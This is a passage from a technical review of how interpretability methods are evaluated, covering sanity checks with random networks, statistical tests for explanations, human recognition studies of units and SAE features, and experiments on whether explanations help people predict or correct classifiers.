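For networks that nobody has manipulated, they propose a check. A good picture for the class "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier, using the units of its last layer because each corresponds to a known class. In every earlier layer $\ell$, they calculated the rank correlation $\rho_\ell$ between the activations for two inputs and rescaled it:

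$$s_\ell = \frac{\rho_\ell(\text{picture, photo of its class}) - \rho_\ell(\text{photos of different classes})}{\rho_\ell(\text{photos of one class}) - \rho_\ell(\text{photos of different classes})}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.23 between a cat photograph and the cat visualisation. The result is (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1. In Inception-V1, the value stayed close to zero for the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. So in most of the network, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for the cat visualisation as to those for photographs of other objects, such as pizzas.

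Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. The evidence is strong for the layer as a whole, but the correlation counts every unit equally. A picture might activate the few units that matter for "cat" while the rest respond to its unnatural colours and textures. They accept such differences in low-level features but point out that the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

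Their theoretical result concerns how much anyone can learn from a function's extremes. Suppose a user knows the inputs that give unit $f$ its highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and wants to predict $f(x)$ for a new input. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes for which the user's worst error is at least this large. This is because two functions can agree at both extremes while one is near its maximum almost everywhere else and the other is near its minimum. Any single prediction will be wrong by half the range for at least one of them.

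The result holds for neural networks in general, even if the user knows that the network was trained in the usual way. A user who knows that the function is convex still can't tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function studied, visualisation is fully reliable only for constants and for straight-line functions of a single input. These results concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

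### Heat maps from random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a clearer test than a rival does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced trained weights with random ones, in the whole network or in one layer at a time, compared the heat maps before and after, and found that some failed the test. For the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so replacing weights of 3 and −1 with 0.5 and 2 changes the explanation completely, as it should. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test, which compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

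*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. It also notes that the numerical comparisons sometimes found a difference between maps that looked very similar. Whether a method passes may therefore depend on how the experimenter measures similarity.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome also depends on the pictures. With one digit on a plain background, a map has little to highlight except the digit, whatever the weights are. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, the maps from trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed from a random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. So a method that fails on simple pictures may still be sensitive to the weights on harder ones.

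### Features of a random language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the original and several random versions of each model. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept only the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and a third was the model before training. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

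For the largest model, the scores of the random and trained versions overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider for small models, in line with a 2023 study of one-layer models in which such scores separated trained from random. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the similarity between random and trained models came only from scoring rules that ignore the description, like those Chen found, because such rules should have scored above chance on the control too.

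A random network may in fact contain something to explain. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list that is mostly zeros, such as one entry for each possible word, and $D$ holds a direction for each entry. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, and an SAE may find it again. A feature for the word "river" then gets an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found evidence in small artificial examples that random networks preserve such structure and may even strengthen it, but they did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

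They therefore looked at how many different tokens activate a feature. If $p_t$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones, so the random models' features mostly followed single words. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because it was also high throughout the control, which has no meaningful features. SAEs may still find more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show it.

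*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions $d_i$ that features add to the reconstruction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a language model used descriptions of these features to predict whether passages would activate them. Its accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the features of an ordinary SAE.

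The restricted SAE can still learn a great deal, which makes this comparison less damaging. The rule allows a direction $0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$, where $d_0$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. This direction has a similarity of 0.6 with $v$, while two random directions in this layer typically have about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed directions are a stricter control. They matched the ordinary SAE when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature (0.70 for both), but did worse when the researchers used features to change one fact while preserving others, such as Paris's country but not its language (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the part that determines when features fire, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

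They also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, all equally common, with about 20 active at a time. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these three recovered only 3 of the directions. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all its features are wrong.

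### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats failures like these as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance.

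In the paper's framework, an explanation is a surrogate that answers questions about a network. The questions, or queries, can concern ordinary behaviour or the effect of an intervention, such as what the network would answer if a researcher forced a unit to a certain value. An interpretability task has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ over queries, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far an answer is wrong. With $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the network's true answer to query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the risk of the explanation is its average error:

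$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

The fidelity of a decision tree fits this scheme. Each query is the network's answer to one input, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of trees, and $D$ is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, so the risk is one minus the fidelity. Researchers can try only a finite number of queries, so they report an estimate, which the paper argues needs a margin of uncertainty like any other.

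More data can't make every task identifiable. A task is identifiable if only one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore. Suppose two units in the fish classifier, A and B, both switch on exactly when a photograph shows fingers, and the network answers "fish" if either is on. A researcher tests each explanation by switching off every unit it leaves out. The explanations "unit A does it", "unit B does it" and "both do it" all pass perfectly. Preferring the shortest explanation still leaves A and B tied, however many photographs the researcher uses.

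Further interventions can separate the candidate explanations. If the researcher forces A on for a photograph without fingers, the network outputs "fish", which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Forcing B on rules out the one that mentions only A, leaving only the explanation that both do it. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. For attention, that would mean reporting the range of weights compatible with a prediction.

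### A null model for probe accuracy

The paper's remedy for high scores from random networks is a hypothesis test. The researcher calculates a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network, repeats the whole procedure on $B$ random versions, and counts how often a random version does at least as well:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

For example, the measure could be the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts whether a film review is positive. The queries are about which label goes with a layer's activations, the permitted explanations are linear classifiers, and the risk is the probe's error rate. If the probe is right on 80% of reviews, it clearly beats guessing. But if 7 out of 100 random networks also reach 80%, then $\hat p = 8/101$, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. This control differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which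 randomises the labels rather than the network.

The paper ran this test on BERT, a 2018 language model, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are often enough to predict sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

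The choice of null model determines what a positive result means. In a third test, the paper used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. The trained layers had therefore added information about location in a form a linear probe could use. If the embeddings had also been random, the test could not have separated that contribution from what was already in the trained embeddings.

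As the paper acknowledges, rejecting a random network is a weak test. It shows that training affected the score, but a wrong explanation of a trained network can also pass. The test can also take a lot of computing time. The paper points out that 20 random versions are enough to reach a $p$-value below 0.05 and that many of its checks need no retraining. But for SAE scores, each random version needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each SAE, so 20 would take about ten days for a single layer.

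The framework also doesn't apply to studies of whether people can use an explanation, because it concerns the network rather than people's understanding.

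## Can people recognise what the scores call interpretable?

Network Dissection and fuzzing scores don't require a person to understand the unit. Other experiments show people examples that activate a unit, then ask them to pick out a new example that also activates it. Their accuracy is itself an explainability score, and researchers also use it to check automatic scores.

### The two-choice task

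In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested channels of Inception V1, the classifier that Geirhos and colleagues later examined. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, the queries. One activates the channel strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

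The reference images were either synthetic feature visualisations or photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline. Ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 channels each. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no references. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and laypeople did about as well as experts.

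The synthetic images therefore give people some information, even though Geirhos and colleagues found that these images activate most of the network quite differently from photographs. The comparison favours photographs because the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this because they see explanations as mainly about how a network handles natural inputs.

They also made the task as easy as they could. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weak query came from the 20 that activated the channel least, and the strong one came from the 110 that activated it most. They describe the results as an upper bound on how much the images help.

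### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about one million labelled ones. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of the answers passed all checks for attention and reliability. They published the data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI).

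With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Networks with more weights or more training data did no better. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit of scale.

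They also tested whether units that fire rarely are easier to recognise, since such a unit might detect one specific thing. They measured sparseness as the average share of positions in a picture where the unit stays at or below zero, and as the share of pictures where it does so at every position. Neither measure had a meaningful relation to people's accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate proxies like sparsity with human experiments, and sparsity failed this test for ordinary units in image networks. The result doesn't settle the question for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn new directions rather than just selecting the sparsest existing units.

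For two of the networks, the team repeated the experiment with less extreme queries. With queries at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy was lower still at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy to recognise from extreme queries were not always easy to recognise from less extreme ones.

One possible reason is that people can answer the easy version correctly even with the wrong idea of what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly would probably all show birds, so a participant who thinks it detects beaks would still choose a bird over an aeroplane. With weaker queries, such as a feathered hat against a toucan's bill, the same participant would make mistakes. The 80% figure therefore measures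 how well people recognise a unit's extremes, which are a very small part of its behaviour.

### Sampling error for one unit

Thirty people judged each unit. If each has a probability $p$ of being right and their answers are independent, the standard error of the unit's score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

for $p = 0.8$. A unit that people truly recognise 80% of the time will usually score between 66% and 94%. If one unit gets 24 correct answers and another gets 27, the difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the second is easier.

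A unit that nobody understands can also get a fairly good score by luck. Someone guessing at random has a 4.9% chance of being right at least 20 times out of 30. With 84 units sampled per network, about four would score 67% or more even if nobody understood any of them.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 30 answers are not fully independent. They come from ten pairs of queries, each judged by three people, and an unusually easy pair makes all three more likely to answer correctly. Averages for a whole network are more reliable. In a pilot study, the standard deviation of scores across units was 0.15, so an average over 84 units has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{84}$, or about 0.016.

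### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units, and testing all of them with people would cost around 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures are. Let $f(q, e)$ be the similarity between query $q$ and reference $e$. The average similarity of a query to a set $E$ of references is

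$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the strongly and weakly activating references, each query has a preference for one set over the other:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) turns the difference between the two preferences into a probability of choosing correctly and averages it over $N = 20$ pairs of queries:

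$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_{+,i} - \Delta_{-,i})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weak query has 0.35 and 0.45. The preferences are 0.30 and −0.10, and their difference is 0.40. If $\alpha$ is 6.25, the probability is $\sigma(2.5)$, or about 0.92.

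The researchers used 5% of the IMI units to set the constant $\alpha$, which adjusts the scores to the range of human accuracy. They report a value of 0.16, which can't be right for the formula as printed. Cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so the score cannot exceed $\sigma(0.64)$, or about 0.65, but the reported scores reach 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it would give values in the reported range.

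The MIS closely matches the human data. Across networks and test conditions, average scores correlated 0.98 with people's accuracy. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that sampling error in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. That limit implies that about a third of the variation between units in the human data is noise. The researchers then calculated the MIS for untested units of two networks, chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each, and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest.

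DreamSim predicts people's answers almost as well as the noise allows, even though it has no access to the network under study. So participants may need only to notice which pictures look alike, without forming any idea of what the unit computes.

Because scoring needed no human participants, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Scores were mostly higher in deeper layers, and wider layers also scored higher. In an exploratory test on image networks, SAE features did not score systematically higher than the original layer, although Paulo and colleagues had found a clear advantage for SAE features over neurons in language models.

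The team also followed one network through training. Before training, its score was above chance and its units responded largely to colour. The score rose to around 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder for people to decode. If so, a high MIS may indicate that a network has learned only simple visual features.

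The researchers hope that a version of the score could become a training objective. That would require new tests with people, because the agreement between DreamSim and human judgement was measured on networks not trained to raise the score.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted recognition to the features of language models. They object to scores that depend on a written description, because a feature may have a meaning that people grasp from examples but can't put into a short sentence. A poor description would then give a good feature a low score.

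In their task, the rater reads five passages of 32 tokens each and tries to pick out the intruder. Four passages activate the feature with similar strength, and the active tokens are marked. The intruder activates other features but not this one, and random tokens in it are marked. A rater who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

On 56 features, people averaged 65%, and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. To compare these figures with the two-choice task, suppose a rater knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. With a chance level of $c$,

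$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

An accuracy of 65% with five options gives $k = 0.56$. The same $k$ would give an accuracy of 78% in the two-choice task, close to the 80% for units in image networks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 65% includes weak activations.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, did the same task on the same features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. It scored somewhat lower than people did on most features. Paulo and Belrose find this encouraging because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

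The sample is too narrow to support much more than that. The researchers did the human ratings, and they know what SAE features tend to look like. All 56 features came from four layers of one language model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Features of a larger model might concern law or chemistry, where a rater's knowledge of the subject would matter more.

People also saw few sets of passages per feature, 10 to 20 on average and only eight for some. With 15 sets and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 12 percentage points. With ten sets, a rater who guesses would score 40% or more on about 12% of meaningless features. The correlation of 0.85 is based on 56 features, so sampling error leaves a range of roughly 0.76 to 0.91. Agreement may also vary between raters. In a smaller comparison of 40 features, with only three to five sets each, two people's scores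 correlated 0.87 with each other, but Claude's correlated 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

Raters may also be able to identify the intruder from the marks alone, without knowing what the feature means. If a feature fires on several adjacent tokens, scattered marks look wrong. Chen found such cues in fuzzing.

Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its activations than the other four. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, Llama 3.1 70B should have found the odd passage around 20% of the time, which is chance. It found a weak passage among four of the strongest in 51% of cases, but a strong one among four weak ones in only about 13%. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of the feature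 and one of the vaguer ones looked out of place.

### Judging descriptions with a crowd

Recognition tasks leave out written descriptions, but many methods produce descriptions that need checking. Earlier studies, including the one for Network Dissection, usually showed raters a unit's strongest inputs and asked whether the description fitted. This can't detect a description that is too broad. If a unit fires only on dogs, "animal" fits all its top pictures, although other animals don't activate it.

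Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, score a description by its correlation with the unit's activations over all pictures. If $a_i$ is the activation for picture $i$, and $c_i$ is the probability that the picture shows the described concept, the score is the average product of the two after standardising each:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i, \qquad \bar a_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}, \quad \bar c_i = \frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

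Computing the activations takes little work, but people have to supply $c_i$. Having three people label all 50,000 pictures in the collection would cost about 600 dollars for one description. A small random sample would usually be useless, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one picture in 1,000, a random sample of 90 pictures has a 91% chance of containing no example of it.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, provides a rough guess $\bar c_i^{\,\text{sig}}$ for each picture, and they select pictures with probability

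$$q_i \propto \big|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{sig}} + \epsilon\big|$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ normally gives every picture some chance of selection. Pictures that activate the unit and seem to show the concept are therefore overrepresented. To correct for this, each picture's weight in the average is inversely proportional to its probability of selection:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,q_i}\;\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

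If a picture was ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling, it counts for a tenth as much. In their tests, this method reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer pictures.

Raters also make mistakes, with an error rate of about 13% in a pilot study. For a concept that appears in one of 1,000 pictures, a single rater would wrongly report it in about 130 of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore don't take a "yes" at face value. If $m$ raters judge a picture and $r$ of them say yes, Bayes' rule with error rate $\eta$ and prior probability $\beta$ gives

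$$P(\text{concept} \mid r) = \frac{(1-\eta)^r\,\eta^{m-r}\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^r\,\eta^{m-r}\,\beta + \eta^r\,(1-\eta)^{m-r}\,(1-\beta)}$$

With a prior of 0.01, two yes votes out of two raise the probability to only 0.31. If the prior is instead SigLIP's estimate for that picture, and that estimate is 0.5, the same votes raise the probability to 0.98. Using SigLIP this way made it possible to collect about a fifth as many ratings, but the result then mixes human and machine judgement.

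The main study cost 720 dollars and compared five methods on 100 units from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, which was restricted here to one concept per unit, choose from a list of concepts using models that link pictures and text. INVERT uses class labels, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write descriptions. In the table, "people" means the version with the constant prior of 0.01, and "automatic" means that SigLIP supplied all the labels.

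| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | ResNet-50, people | ViT, automatic | ViT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

For the ViT, the human and automatic rankings are identical. For the ResNet, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second and the other four keep their order. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are reliable for ranking methods.

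The agreement is good, but SigLIP helped to produce the winning explanations, supplied the automatic scores and guided the choice of pictures. With the constant prior, the winner leads second place by only about 1.2 standard errors for each network, if the averages are independent. A paired comparison could be more precise, because the methods described the same units. The lead is larger when SigLIP also provides the prior.

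All of these correlations are low. A value of 0.178 means that the description accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. The correlations are low partly because the labels are noisy and a single concept can't capture a graded response. Even so, descriptions that look right beside the pictures that activate a unit most strongly leave most of its behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods based on language models did poorly because they describe only the strongest activations.

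### Recognised but perhaps unused

All these experiments concern how a unit's activation relates to its inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that judging explanations of a unit's effect on the output would require a different method.

Suppose a unit in the fish classifier fires exactly when a photograph shows a hand, and all its weights to the next layer are zero. People would recognise it easily, and the description "hand" would correlate strongly with its activation, but removing it wouldn't change any of the classifier's answers. Other units, like the reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B, are hard to recognise but still affect the output.

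Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 suggestion by Morcos and others that easily understood units matter less to a network than other units. If that is true, choosing units with high recognition scores would mean studying those that contribute least. Researchers could test the suggestion by switching off the units in the IMI data one at a time and comparing the network's loss in accuracy with each unit's recognition score.

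Agreement between raters doesn't show that they can predict the network's behaviour. Two people can agree that a unit detects hands and still not know whether the network will answer "fish". Barez and colleagues therefore score raters' agreement separately from how much an explanation improves people's predictions.

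## Do higher scores help people predict or correct a network?

People who understand a network's decisions should be able to predict its answers to new inputs and notice when those answers are wrong. Several experiments have tested these abilities, and two also compared the results with automatic scores.

### Two kinds of utility

Barez and colleagues propose a separate measure for each ability. Explanation utility is their name for the gain in correct predictions over what people achieve unaided. Debugging utility is the corresponding gain in repaired errors:

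$$U_{\text{debug}} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Suppose 20 people study some of the fish classifier's answers with heat maps, and 20 others study the same answers without them. Each person then predicts the classifier's output for ten new photographs. If the first group is right 156 times out of 200 and the second 132 times, the explanation utility is 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21. Each group also tries to fix 50 of the classifier's errors. The first group fixes 20 and the second fixes 15, so the debugging utility is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. With only 50 attempts per group, the standard error is 0.09, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

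Barez and colleagues also suggest asking people to identify the cause of an error and timing them. They warn that expertise can distort the results, because an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

Utility can be high even if nobody has learned anything about the network. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered inputs, and it displays a predicted probability. Anyone who sees that probability while guessing the network's output can read off the answer. People can also predict an accurate network well by giving the right answer themselves.

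### Predicting classifiers of text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, and they balanced the test inputs between right and wrong answers by the network. The 32 participants, all students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 answers. In one task, they predicted how a network would classify sentences from film reviews. In the other, they predicted whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year, using census records.

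In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted the answer for an edited version of that input.

Besides LIME, the students used four methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the model's answer almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the answer. The composite method combines these three with LIME. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns split the results by type of data, and the last two by type of test.

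| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

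Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on tables and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test, are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out useful effects from the other methods.

The students always made their first predictions without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains. Practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's 11-point gain, since the other methods gained at most 5 points on the same data.

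*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants. The models behaved identically but differed in how many input features they had and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at simulating its predictions, which supports using the number of input features as a proxy for simulatability.

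Seeing how the model worked helped the participants predict it, but didn't make them better at following it when doing so would have helped them. It even made them worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Heat maps and new pictures

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heat map with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted its answers for new pictures without heat maps. A separate group saw each kind of map, which avoids the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design. A control group saw maps that show what stands out to the human eye and contain no information about the classifier.

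Their utility score is a ratio instead of a difference. For people who have studied $K$ examples,

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{trained with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{trained without})}$$

and the final score combines three training sessions. The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second involved telling apart leaves that non-experts find hard to classify, and the third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier got wrong.

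| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM, which builds its map from the activations and gradients of a late hidden layer, did best on the first task. Averaged over the sessions, people predicted 82% of the classifier's answers with it and 62% without explanations. On ImageNet, GradCAM had the lowest score, and no method improved on the baseline. This is likely because a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detects in them. Location is enough for the husky classifier because a map that highlights the snow reveals the rule.

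Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall. GradCAM has a slightly higher plain average across the three scores (1.11 against 1.09), so which method ranks first depends on how one combines the tasks.

### Noticing a wrong answer

People often need to decide whether to accept a network's answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers, including GradCAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust the predictions, even incorrect ones, but they still could not tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

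Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, studied the same decision in more detail. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label that a 34-layer network had given it, and the network's confidence. They then had to decide whether the label was right. One group had no further help, and each of the other groups saw one kind of explanation:

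- GradCAM.
- Extremal perturbation (EP), which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest confidence.
- Salient-object detection (SOD), a heat map of the main object that comes from a separate network and ignores the classifier.
- Nearest neighbours, which are the three training pictures with the predicted label that most resemble the photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

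| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| SOD | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with GradCAM or SOD, and their results with the three heat maps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or EP than with no explanation. Three similar pictures help less when the choice is between two breeds that a layperson can't tell apart.

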